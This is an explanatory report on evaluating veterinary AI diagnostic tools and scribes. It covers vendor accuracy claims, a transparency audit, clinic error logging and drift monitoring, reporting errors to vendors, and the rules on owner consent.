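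The Pomerantz experiment used CT, cytology or tissue samples to confirm the nodules, while Vetology judges its classifiers against board-certified radiologists' readings of radiographs. If a nodule is too faint for the radiologist to see, Vetology's method counts the case as negative, and the software's failure to detect it does not lower its measured sensitivity. The table therefore does not prove that Vetology's sensitivity has risen by 18 points since the Pomerantz experiment.

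The published predictive values need similar care. For nodules towards the front of the chest, the share of positive reports that were right rose from 4.3% on the earlier page to 42.5% on the November page. Most of this rise comes from a change in the prevalence used in the calculation, not from the software. The earlier page used the condition's prevalence in Vetology's clinical database, 0.65%, while the November page uses its prevalence among the test cases, 3.49%. At 0.65%, the new version's positive reports would be right about 12% of the time. Vetology explains that its prevalence figures do not tell vets how often they will meet a condition in their own patients, but a vet who looked only at the headline number could easily be misled.

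These figures improve on the independent tests because they come from thousands of cases per condition and let a vet look up the condition in question. Figures for each condition are useful because performance varies widely within one product. In dogs, Vetology's sensitivity is 99.2% for late pregnancy, when the fetal skeletons are visible on the film, but 65.2% for a change in the size of the left kidney. However, the company's own data scientists produced the figures, and it has an interest in favorable results. It invites outside researchers to check them.

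### An audit of what vendors publish

Most vendors publish much less than this. For *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, Brundage (2026) spent a week in November 2025 searching conference exhibitor lists, business directories, app stores and the web for clinical AI products on sale to North American veterinarians. He found 71, including 47 that work with text, such as scribes and chatbots, and 19 that analyze images. He saved a copy of each vendor's website and scored it against a 25-item checklist adapted from standards for human medicine.

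The items cover training data, testing, safety and usability. A product received credit for an item only if its website gave something specific, such as the number of training images. Phrases like "world-class accuracy" did not count, and an accuracy percentage counted only if the vendor also gave a sample size, a confidence interval or a study to support it.

The average score was 6.4%, or between one and two items out of 25. The vendors of 45 products (63.3%) disclosed nothing on the checklist. The other 26 products averaged about 17%.

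| Disclosed publicly | Image readers (19) | Text tools (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 36.8% | 2.1% |
| Testing on cases kept separate from the training data | 26.3% | 2.1% |
| Confidence intervals | 15.8% | 0% |
| Known ways the tool fails | 5.3% | 0% |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the animals in the data | 0% | 2.1% |

Vendors disclosed the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in the data for only one of the 71 products, a text tool. A vet could not have learned from any of the 19 vendors' websites how many French bulldogs an image reader was trained on. Disclosure was worst overall for text tools, although clinics use them most. Brundage accepts that free text is harder to score than a yes-or-no reading of an image, but points out that describing the training data requires no complicated statistics.

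A vendor may cite a good study that covers only a small part of its product, which Brundage calls "partial validation". For example, a company may have peer-reviewed evidence that its software detects fluid around the lungs and then sell it as a complete radiology service covering dozens of other conditions. Texas A&M University reports that RadAnalyzer, an app that measures the size of a dog's heart on a radiograph, is about as accurate as trained clinicians. That result is useful for monitoring heart disease, but it is not evidence of how well an app detects lung nodules.

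Vendors may have sound test data that they share only during a sale or under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage's audit of public websites excluded such material because he wanted to know what a vet could learn before talking to a salesperson. So the audit shows that most vendors don't publish evidence, not that they have none. A clinic that asks for test results may get them, and a refusal would also be informative.

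Brundage also did all the scoring himself. He rescored 14 products a week later and got nearly the same results, which shows that he was consistent but not that another reader would have agreed with him. The highest reported score, 55.6%, looks odd because 25 equally weighted yes-or-no items can only produce multiples of 4%. A small inconsistency like this would not change the overall findings.

The audit describes the market in November 2025, and at least one vendor has since disclosed more. On 31 March 2026 Vetology (2026) announced that it had increased the number of metrics it publishes per classifier from four to eleven. The disclosures in the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's draft framework overlap heavily with Brundage's checklist, so repeating the audit could show whether voluntary disclosure works.

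A high score would not mean that a tool is accurate, because a vendor gets the same credit for publishing a bad result as a good one. Earlier in 2026, Vetology's page listed a classifier that checked dogs for bronchial pattern, a sign of airway disease. It flagged 52% of the dogs that had the pattern and 39% of those that didn't, so a positive result was only weak evidence that a dog had it. By November the page no longer listed the classifier. Publishing the figures at least let customers know to ignore that part of the report. Clinics whose vendors publish nothing may be relying on classifiers just as weak.

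Brundage proposes an accreditation body to check vendors' claims independently. The profession would first have to agree on what such a body should test. Ryan Appleby, a co-author of the SignalRAY commentary, says in AAHA's *AI radiology tools in vet med* that vets have not agreed on who should carry out third-party validation or what it should cover.

### Updates, other patients and outcomes

All of these accuracy tests are retrospective, meaning that researchers ran software on radiographs that vets had already taken. Such tests are relatively quick and put no animal at risk, but their results go out of date when vendors retrain the software. The SignalRAY study used software from July 2022 and the six-service test used versions from late 2024. Today's versions may well be better, since retraining can fix the faults a study found. Ndiaye and colleagues note that SignalRAY has no version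 numbers and changes continuously, so a clinic cannot tell how much its software has changed since they tested it.

The results may not apply to other animals either. The Pomerantz experiment included 56 dogs with nodules. If one in twenty of them was a French bulldog, the sensitivity for that breed would be based on about three dogs. Vetology's test sets are large enough that it could report accuracy by breed, but its page reports it only by species. The company says its figures come from skeletally mature animals and warns that normal features of a growing animal can look like disease. In a puppy, for example, the thymus, a gland in the chest that shrinks with age, is easy to mistake for fluid.

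Equipment and technique cause similar problems, partly because tests tend to leave out images the software can't handle. Kim and colleagues excluded 19 of 500 chest radiographs of dogs for technical reasons when they tested Vetology's software, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography*, a 2025 review. Ndiaye and colleagues excluded imaging studies of non-diagnostic quality. In a clinic, the vet has to repeat a blurred radiograph or decide without it.

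An accuracy score also doesn't measure what happened to the animals. Two services could each miss 30% of intestinal obstructions and have different effects. One might miss blockages that a vet can feel through the abdominal wall, so the dogs go to surgery anyway, while the other might miss blockages that nobody suspects until the bowel perforates. To tell these services apart, researchers would have to follow the dogs after their vets read the AI report and compare them with similar dogs whose vets had no AI report.

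## Observation of tools in use: logging errors and reporting them to vendors

After a vet relies on an AI report to decide whether a dog needs surgery, that vet or another usually learns more about the dog. A clinic can learn from such cases by logging what the tool reported and what turned out to be true. The method is simple, but the figures are easy to misread, and a badly designed log can make a poor tool look excellent.

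### What each entry records

The log needs an entry for every use of the tool, including those nobody questions, because ten wrong readings in 50 uses is a much higher error rate than ten in 5,000. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system whose staff use a language model to search and summarise patient records. The platform stores each use of a saved task with the response, citations, cost and user feedback, so staff could check samples of the output, retest tasks after the model changed, and find the affected users when a defect emerged. Users ran 752 saved tasks 15,322 times, but only two of those tasks completed central review for use across the whole system. However, the study covered just the first 29 days after everyone gained access.

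An entry for the dog with the anal sac tumour might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Labrador, nine years old, chest radiographs before surgery, slightly rotated | Shows whether errors cluster by breed, machine or positioning |
| Tool version | Version number, or the date if the vendor gives none | Separates errors before and after an update |
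| AI output | "No nodules", copied word for word, with any confidence score | Preserves the answer, since a rerun may give a different one |
| Clinician's decision | Vet saw no nodules before opening the report, agreed with it and operated | Shows how often vets correct the tool or overturn it wrongly |
| Reference standard | CT five weeks later found an 8 mm nodule | Shows whether the output was right |
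| Reason for the check | Dog developed a cough | Distinguishes random checks from suspicious cases |
| Outcome | Surgery went ahead although the cancer may already have spread | Separates serious errors from harmless ones |

Software could fill in the tool's version and output automatically. The reference standard will be blank at first for nearly every case, so someone has to go back after a few months and look for a scan, a tissue sample or a later visit. "No follow-up" is also a useful entry, because it keeps the clinic from counting an unchecked reading as correct.

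Clinicians' responses to the tool are easier to record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, covers 1,469 encounters in which clinicians received advice from a language model. The advice led to no changes in 62% of encounters, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. In one case, the model's advice mentioned long-standing faecal soiling in a child with a cough and abdominal pain, and the clinician added a diagnosis and a treatment plan. But without a reference standard, the percentages can't show whether clinicians were right to leave their plans unchanged in 62% of encounters.

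### Who decides that an output was wrong

The CT scan in the example does not prove that the AI reader made a mistake, because the nodule may have grown in the five weeks after the radiograph. Someone has to look at the original film again. The vet who signed the report is a poor choice because they have a stake in the answer and already know where the nodule is, which makes it much easier to see. A colleague or an outside radiologist could read the film, preferably mixed in with some normal films, without seeing the AI report or the CT result.

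A trial in human primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, offers a good model for the harder cases. When the software had raised a high-severity alert, an expert panel separately judged the quality of its advice, whether the clinician followed it, and whether the clinician's choice was justified. The separation matters because a vet can reasonably accept a wrong report if the nodule was invisible on the film, or carelessly reject a correct one. A log that records only who was wrong would treat both as the same kind of failure.

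Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a similar review of AI errors by a standing group with clinical, patient safety and computing expertise. The group would be independent of AI developers and vendors, have the authority to assign corrective action, and set a threshold for reporting errors to management, the vendor or a regulator. A practice with three vets cannot staff such a group, but it could swap cases with another practice. Swapping cases would also help when the practice's owner chose the software and is reluctant to hear that it was a mistake.

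According to the proposal, US law may protect the material that such a group produces if the group works within a recognised patient safety system. The protection is meant to help people speak more freely by making their words less likely to be used against them. A vet who thinks the log could end up before a licensing board has a good reason to leave errors out of it.

### The misses that never reach the log

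Clinicians usually order another test after a positive report but not after a clear one. The log therefore mostly contains checked positives, which causes verification bias, the distortion that occurs when some results are checked more often than others.

In the earlier example of 1,000 dogs, based on the 2023 lung nodule test, the distortion would be large if the clinic followed up all 87 positive reports but only one in ten of the 913 clear ones.

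| | All 1,000 dogs | Dogs the clinic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules present, tool reported them | 28 | 28 |
| Nodules present, tool reported none | 22 | About 2 |
| Nodules absent, tool reported them | 59 | 59 |
| Nodules absent, tool reported none | 891 | About 89 |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |

The true sensitivity was 55.4% before rounding to whole dogs. The tool misses almost half of the nodules and rarely flags a healthy dog, but the log makes it appear to catch nearly every nodule and often raise false alarms in healthy dogs. A clinic that believed its log would become less careful with clear reports, which are the ones with missed nodules.

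The predictive values are unaffected if the clinic chooses at random which one in ten dogs to follow up. About a third of positive reports are right and about 2.4% of clear reports are wrong, both among the dogs followed up and among all 1,000. But clinics seldom choose at random, and instead follow up dogs that get worse and dogs whose owners can pay for a scan. Misses will be more common among dogs that get worse after a clear report than among all dogs with clear reports.

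The remedy is to check a random sample of the clear reports and scale up the result. The clinic could choose every case whose number ends in 7, so that nobody's suspicions affect the choice. If a one-in-ten sample contains two misses, the best estimate is about 20 misses among all the clear reports, which lowers the estimated sensitivity from 93% to about 58%.

This estimate is still rough. With 22 misses among the clear reports, there is about a 10% chance that the sample contains none of them, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%, and a 24% chance that it contains just one, which would give 74%. The clinic could sample more heavily where an error would do the most harm, such as chest films before cancer surgery, as long as it logs each group's sampling rate so that it can scale up each group's results correctly.

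Cost is the main obstacle. No practice will give CT scans to 91 apparently healthy dogs to test its software. A radiologist could reread their films instead, which would find visible nodules but not those too faint to show. Calling the owners six months later would catch some of the rest. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews in human medicine, lists how to audit tools when the correct answers arrive late or for only a few cases among the unsettled research questions.

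### What 60 clean checks can rule out

Suppose a clinic has a radiologist reread 60 randomly chosen films that the software called clear, and the radiologist finds no missed nodules. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 5% of the software's clear reports could still be wrong. If 5% were wrong, the chance of finding no misses in 60 films would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%.

When *n* checks find no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A clinic would need about 300 checks with no errors found to bring that limit down to 1%.

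A limit of 5% rules out very little here. In a clinic where 5% of dogs have nodules, software that reported every film as clear would be wrong in 5% of its clear reports, so 60 checks without an error barely distinguish a working tool from one that detects nothing. The tool in the example, which misses nearly half of all nodules, would get through 60 checks without an error about 23% of the time.

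Even a log too small to measure a miss rate can be useful. A single entry can show that the software reads the wrong side of the body or was not designed for puppies. Three misses in French bulldogs are too few to establish an error rate, but they are reason enough to contact the vendor.

### Detecting drift

A tool that passed its first checks can still get worse. The causes listed in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, include new patients, new equipment, and changes in coding practice and in the care patients receive before the tool processes their data.

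Error counts also go up and down by chance, so the clinic needs a way to tell real changes from random ones. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool followed for 19 weeks after launch. The tool's score for distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect) averaged about 0.70 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. Someone who looked only at the worst quarter might have concluded that the tool was failing.

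A control chart, a method that factories have used for about a century, sets a limit for this kind of variation. Suppose a group of practices has a radiologist recheck 200 random readings a month, and 6% are usually wrong. The expected count is 12 errors. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the count usually strays by chance, is

√(200 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 3.4.

The chart plots the number of errors each month and has a line at about 22, three standard deviations above the usual level. A month with 23 or more errors would very rarely occur by chance, so it is reason to investigate.

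Control charts are good at catching sudden failures but slow to catch gradual ones. If the error rate rose from 6% to 9%, the group would see about 18 errors in an average month, still under the line. The count would have roughly a 13% chance of crossing the line in any one month, so the group would wait about seven months on average for the alarm.

A running-sum test (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month the group subtracts 15, halfway between the acceptable count of 12 and the unacceptable count of 18, from that month's count and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The group investigates when the total reaches 10. These counts are invented.

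| Month | Errors in 200 checks | Errors minus 15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | +4 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | +2 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | +5 | 12: investigate |

No month came near 23 errors, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, the running sum would detect a rise to 9% in about four months on average.

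The mathematics is well established, but evidence on using it for clinical AI is thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 review, found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. It found one guideline, which gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. Splitting the log by breed or machine could reveal this, but each part would contain fewer cases, so the alarm would take longer to trigger.

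A single practice that can't pay for 200 rechecks a month can track how often the tool reports disease, which is cheaper and needs no reference standard. Based on Vetology's published figures for nodules towards the front of the chest, the February 2026 version would flag about 30 of 200 dogs if 5% had nodules, and the August version about 14. A vet who kept count would notice the drop, but couldn't tell from the count alone whether the software was raising fewer false alarms or missing more nodules.

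### Why an update restarts the count

After an update, the old checks describe software that the clinic no longer uses. Suppose a practice group has checked 300 clear reports and found no misses, which suggests a miss rate of at most about 1%. The vendor then replaces the software, and the group finds no misses in the next 30 reports it checks. Only those 30 checks apply to the new version, and they are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. If the group keeps counting from the start, the 300 good results from the old version will dilute any early errors in the new one.

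A fixed test set gives a faster answer. The practice keeps, say, 100 old dog radiographs with answers confirmed by CT or surgery and runs them through the software after each update. The films are the same each time, so any difference in the results comes from the software. If the vendor doesn't announce versions, as with SignalRAY, running the set every month could reveal a change. The set stops being a fair test if the vendor trains the software on films that customers upload, so the practice should ask about this first.

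*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat every update as a formal change, with validation criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. Most clinics cannot reverse an update to a service that runs on the vendor's servers. They can only stop using it, or have vets read without it until the new version passes validation.

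*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2024) describes a stage called shadow mode, in which a tool runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. A clinic could do the same for a few weeks after a major update. Pacholec and colleagues work in veterinary laboratory medicine, where staff routinely validate new methods and check that equipment stays accurate. They note that AI has no standardised equivalent for validation or maintenance, and that some experts expect such a system to be prohibitively expensive without industry support.

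### Reviewing the log and pausing the tool

Someone should look at a serious error on the day it comes to light, while a monthly review suits the totals. The clinic also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, because after an error there will always be an argument for waiting for more data. Reasonable triggers include:

- a wrong output that contributed to euthanasia or unnecessary surgery
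- a run of similar errors in one breed or on one machine
- an alarm from the control chart or running sum
- an update that does worse on the fixed test set.

These are suggestions, since *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* treats the choice of measures that should trigger action as unsettled. The pause can be partial, so a practice could stop using knee software on French bulldogs but keep using it on labradors. During a pause, vets lose whatever the tool was catching, so the practice should know what it will do instead, such as sending the films to a radiologist.

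Amoei and colleagues would give named people the power to pause a tool and require them to order a new audit after any material version change or safety signal. Reviewers would concentrate on the riskiest outputs, such as rare presentations and unsupported citations, instead of checking a fixed share of cases. This should find more errors per hour of work, but a random sample is still the only way to measure how many errors occur where nobody expected them. Amoei and colleagues also suggest a rise in the number of cases that the clinician and the model both get wrong as a useful warning sign.

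Two hospital deployments in Britain suggest that stop rules are easy to neglect. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* retrospectively applied a checklist to both. When the tools went live, data protection and procurement paperwork was relatively complete, while monitoring and stop rules were among the less complete areas. The researchers did not test whether different assessors would have scored the deployments the same way.

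### What hospital studies found in AI-written records

Logging how much clinicians change an AI scribe's drafts is a poor way to measure safety, as studies from human hospitals show.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool at NYU Langone Health in New York that summarises a patient's hospital stay. They took 100 admissions from December 2023, each with one summary written by the patient's doctors and one by the tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten junior doctors edited both without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, giving 200 evaluations in all. The test took place before launch, so none of the summaries guided anyone's care.

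The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctor-written text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The senior doctors did rate the AI summaries more complete after editing, but they also contained more false statements. The senior doctors judged that the doctor-written version had fewer false statements in 52 of the 200 evaluations and the AI version in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, the difference was slight.

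Doctors may therefore edit a draft less either because it is better or because they read it less carefully. Small and colleagues acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short for doctors to catch errors they would normally find. The software is also out of date. It had to summarise summaries to fit the models' limits, which often scrambled the order of events, and newer models don't need to do this. Pairs of senior doctors gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. A clinic that asks one vet to decide whether a note contains an error should expect other vets to disagree similarly often.

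After the study, NYU Langone linked each fact in a summary to the note it came from, so doctors could check it quickly. The hospital also planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) shows more clearly what reviewers miss, because it compares AI drafts with the final records. The trial, in a children's emergency department, randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts.

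| | Number |
|---|---|
| AI drafts that clinicians edited | 48 of 58 |
| Unsupported additions that clinicians removed | 18 of 22 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations that clinicians caught | 6 of 22 |
| Final records, AI or conventional, with a seriously consequential discrepancy | 0 of 117 |

These clinicians edited 83% of the drafts, but 16 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations still reached the final record. An invented symptom stands out to someone who has just examined the child, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary medical language. The same error could occur in veterinary notes, where "ADR" often means "ain't doing right". A scribe trained on human records might write "adverse drug reaction" instead, and the next vet might then avoid a drug the animal needs.

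The trial found no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-drafted records, which is reassuring, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place in a single department and did not follow the children's health after discharge. Families in the two groups understood the documents almost equally well.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) shows where such errors tend to occur. Of 100 summaries that GPT-4 wrote from emergency records, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. Invented information was most common in the treatment plan, and omissions were most common in the history and physical examination. Most errors were minor, with an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes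 possible. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the rates may be much lower today. Still, a vet with two minutes to check a note could reasonably start with the drugs and then look for missing examination findings.

A practice has to keep the unedited AI draft and compare it with the final note and the recording, for a random sample of consultations, to learn what vets miss. In an invented example from AAVSB's slides, a vet signs AI-written notes without reading them, and an audit later finds wrong doses, misattributed treatments and text from other patients' notes. Checking a small sample each month would probably have found these errors sooner.

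*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on scribes for doctors, argues that evaluation should extend to the other staff who use the record. The receptionist who sends out the discharge instructions and the specialist who receives a referral may notice errors that the note's author missed. These staff need an easy way to log those errors.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

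*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals. In 2024, 58.1% of them monitored AI after launch, but most of these did not check continuously for drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both may be true, because a hospital can report that it monitors AI even if it monitors only one of its 20 tools.

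Clinicians may have little part in the monitoring that does happen. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That goes too far, because a study can omit a monitoring system that exists, particularly if it focuses on how the tool was developed. The result is better evidence that researchers neglect the subject than that hospitals do. Yesil's article also does not name the review, so the count is hard to check.

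If large hospitals with their own computing departments often fail to monitor AI tools, a veterinary practice is unlikely to manage full monitoring alone. It can keep the log and check a small sample. Turning those observations into an error rate requires combining data from many clinics, which only the vendor can currently do.

### What to send the vendor, and what to expect back

"Your software missed a tumour" gives an engineer nothing to work with. A useful report contains:

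- the original image or recording, without the owner's details
- the date, time and software version
- the exact output
- the correct answer and the test that established it
- what happened to the animal
- how the clinic found the error, and how many similar cases it has checked.

People reporting an error can easily forget to include the number of cases checked, but that number lets the vendor distinguish one miss in five French bulldogs from one miss in 500.

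In return, the vendor should say whether it could reproduce the error, what caused it and whether other customers have reported it. If the vendor changes the software, it should tell the clinic which version contains the correction and whether accuracy changed for other conditions. Most importantly, if the fault affected earlier readings, the vendor should identify them so that vets can recall the animals. The record-search platform shows that this is feasible when the system logs each use.

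In its draft framework, the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance expects vendors to disclose information on updates and accuracy, give clear contacts and a route for reporting incidents, publish release notes and describe how they monitor for drift. Under known risks, it asks whether the developer has a transparent process for recording errors, invites reports from users and has a plan to act on substantive ones.

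The draft asks whether an error-recording process exists but does not require one, so a vendor could answer "no" and still have disclosed the information. The minimum expectation for that item is only a summary of how the tool can fail, and it does not mention the process. The draft also sets no deadline for a reply and does not ask vendors to publish the number of reports they receive or to warn other customers. A clinic that wants any of these will have to negotiate them into its contract, and a large practice group has far more influence in that negotiation than a single practice.

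The complaints vendors receive will have the same verification bias as the clinics' logs, because clinics discover false positives more readily than misses. A vendor that adjusted its software to reduce complaints could therefore make it flag fewer animals and miss more disease. To prevent this, the vendor would need to look for misses actively, for example by paying radiologists to reread a random sample of studies reported as clear.

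### The missing repository

A report to the vendor helps other clinics only if the vendor shares it. AAVSB points out that no established repositories exist for reporting errors by veterinary AI, and says devices may therefore fail in unpredictable ways that are hard to identify. A vet who finds that a tool misreads bulldogs has no obvious place to check whether others have seen the same error. The FDA's voluntary form for individual complaints does not give vets a shared record to search before they buy or use a tool.

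Human medicine has such a record. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving devices for human patients, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to the agency or the manufacturer. The FDA puts reports in a public database but warns that, because of under-reporting, nobody can use it to work out how often a device fails. The database also does not record how many times clinicians used the device without trouble.

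AI errors are probably even easier to overlook than mechanical ones. A stopped pump is plainly a device failure, but when software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record only a human error. A veterinary repository would have the same problem, along with fewer confirmed diagnoses and no legal duty to report. Vets would also be reporting mistakes for which the AAVSB holds them and their facility solely responsible.

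A repository could still be useful without measuring error rates. If ten clinics each reported one missed obstruction in the same breed after the same update, the vendor would have a specific fault to investigate. For that to work, reports would need to include the software version, and someone other than the vendor would need to read them. Letting vets report anonymously might bring in more cases, though it would make individual reports harder to verify.

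## Owner consent: surveys, competing rules and the ethical argument

Error reports help later patients, but the owner of the dog with the anal sac tumour has to decide about surgery now. Consent does not lower the tool's error rate, so it can help this dog only through the owner's choices, such as paying for a radiologist's opinion before cancelling the operation.

### Notice, data permission and informed consent

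People use "consent" to mean three different things. Notice means telling owners that the clinic uses AI, perhaps with a sign at reception. Data permission lets the clinic send a recording or an X-ray to the vendor, or lets the vendor reuse it to train software. Informed consent covers the AI's part in a clinical decision and requires the most from the vet. Under Wisconsin's definition, which AAVSB quoted in slides from July 2026, the vet must explain the diagnostic and treatment options, the risks and the prognosis in a way the client understands, and the client must agree.

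An owner may be happy for software to read the X-ray but not for the vendor to train a model on it. Permission to train is also hard to take back, because attackers can sometimes extract personal details from a trained model even after the developer has deleted the original data (Coghlan and Quinn, 2023, *Ethics of using artificial intelligence (AI) in veterinary medicine*). The clinic therefore needs to ask the owner before it uploads anything.

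AI scribes raise a further problem because they record everyone in the room. "We're recording everything, what the client says, what the kids say," a veterinary radiologist said in *From Guidelines to Practice*, an account of Germinder's interviews with 19 leaders in the profession. The owner can agree to the recording, but a friend who came along may not know about it.

### How the rules differ

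Regulators and professional bodies disagree about which of the three a clinic needs. *Using AI in practice*, from the Veterinary Services Regulatory Board of South Australia, is one of the stricter documents, though the board describes it as a reference tool rather than formal policy. The table compares it with guidance from North America and Britain.

| Source | AI that helps with a diagnosis | AI scribe | Reuse of data |
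|---|---|---|---|
| AAVSB | Written consent each time, with a human-only option | Notice and a chance to opt out | Avoid contracts that let the vendor use or sell practice data without telling the practice |
| South Australian board | Informed consent before use | Permission before recording, with no effect on care if the owner refuses | Find out whether client data trains the model |
| RCVS | No separate consent rule | No separate consent rule | Client's consent before the data trains a tool |
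| Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance (draft) | Practice chooses between notice and consent | Practice chooses between notice and consent | Vendor states the purpose and whether it anonymises the data |

AAVSB wants written consent whenever AI takes part in a decision or interacts directly with the patient, and wants the vet to record the discussion and the owner's choice. Its 2025 paper is inconsistent about AI used for paperwork. It lists informed consent as the minimum when AI helps to write or summarise medical records, but for a tool that transcribes an examination it accepts notice and an opt-out, which a sign in the room could provide. It also says owners may not need to know about AI that writes reminder emails, but that vets should tell them when AI goes through old records to produce reminders.

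The 2026 slides by Beth Venit, AAVSB's chief veterinary officer, are simpler. In them, high-risk uses such as diagnostic radiology need written consent, and without it the clinic should stop using the tool. Transcription needs a spoken notice or a sign, and scheduling reminders need very little if the record system is secure. One slide has a question mark beside the notice for medium-risk uses, and another links to an article on whether California requires everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording. A sign may meet a veterinary board's requirements without meeting those of a state's recording law.

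In South Australia, the Surveillance Devices Act 2016 already covers audio and visual recording. The Veterinary Services Regulatory Board of South Australia suggests combining prominent signs, individual signed forms and a spoken explanation. This combination is better than a sign alone, which an owner carrying a sick dog may miss. Vets should also warn owners that the notes may include remarks by anyone in the room, and that another vet, or the board if someone complains, may later read them. Two Iowa hospitals described in AVMA's *Balancing technology and human touch* record appointments through microphones in their examination rooms, so they make a consent document available at check-in, though owners may not read it.

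The RCVS concentrates on data, advising vets to be open with clients about how AI processes data in the practice. It calls this the simplest and safest way to avoid compliance problems. The BVA likewise treats consent largely as a matter of privacy and trust. A British vet could follow the RCVS's advice on data without telling the owner that software had helped to diagnose the dog. The vet's ordinary duty to discuss diagnosis and treatment would still apply, but the advice does not cover when AI's part in them is important enough to mention.

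Under the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's draft, the vendor tells the practice when questions of notice or consent are likely to arise and supplies wording for owners that the practice can edit. The vendor also states whether the software lets an owner opt out, which is useful because a promise to respect refusals means little if the software automatically reads every radiograph the clinic uploads. But the draft leaves the choice between notice and consent to the practice, so two clinics using the same tool could tell owners very different things.

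The American and European veterinary radiology colleges are closer to AAVSB's position. According to Animal Health Digest's *ACVR ECVDI issue position statement on artificial intelligence*, they want vets to tell owners when AI has a diagnostic role, discuss the tool's benefits and drawbacks, and have another diagnostic plan ready in case the owner declines. Germinder found no consensus among the 19 leaders on whether or how to disclose AI use, although they agreed more as the stakes rose. Most of these leaders hold senior positions or promote change in the profession, so their views may differ from those of vets in ordinary practice.

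### What to tell the owner before AI reads the chest radiographs

The owner of the dog with the anal sac tumour needs to know how often the tool is wrong, who will check the result, what the alternatives are and what they cost. The example below assumes, as before, that 10% of dogs having this check have lung nodules. It uses Vetology's published August 2026 figures for nodules towards the front of the chest, a sensitivity of 73.4% and a specificity of 96.4%.

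| Point | What the vet might say |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "Software can check these X-rays for spots that may mean the cancer has spread to the lungs." |
| Accuracy | "Out of 100 dogs having this check, about 10 have spots. By the company's figures, the software finds 7 of those and misses 3. It also reports spots in about 3 dogs that have none." |
| Limits | "Those are the company's own figures, and they don't tell us how well it does with her breed." |
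| Review | "I'll read the X-rays myself before I look at the software's answer, but I'm not a radiologist." |
| Alternatives and cost | "A radiologist can read them instead, or we can do a CT scan, which shows smaller spots. Here is the price of each and how long it takes." |
| Next step | "If the report says there are spots, I'd want a radiologist or a scan to confirm them before we cancel surgery or talk about putting her to sleep." |
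| Data | "The company receives the X-rays. I can tell you what it does with them, and whether you can say no to that." |
| Refusal | "If you'd rather not use the software, I'll read the X-rays without it." |

Counts out of 100 dogs are easier to follow than sensitivity and specificity, and they show the owner that about three in ten reports of nodules are false alarms. A clear report lowers the chance of nodules from 10% to about 3%, which is reassuring but not a guarantee. The vet should adjust the 10% if this kind of tumour spreads to the lungs more or less often.

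AAVSB would add the vet's experience with the tool and some details of how the developer trained it. Its list omits cost, which many owners will need to know before choosing. Coghlan and Quinn include cost, along with the likely outcomes of each option, the chance of needing more tests and the strength of the evidence. If the vendor has published no accuracy figures, the vet can only tell the owner that, and the owner may sensibly decide to pay for a radiologist.

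The owner also isn't told how often the vet misreads chest films without help, a figure almost no vet could supply. An owner who hears that the software misses three nodules in ten may choose the vet's unaided reading because it comes with no error rate, even though it could be less accurate. The vet should at least explain that human readers miss nodules too.

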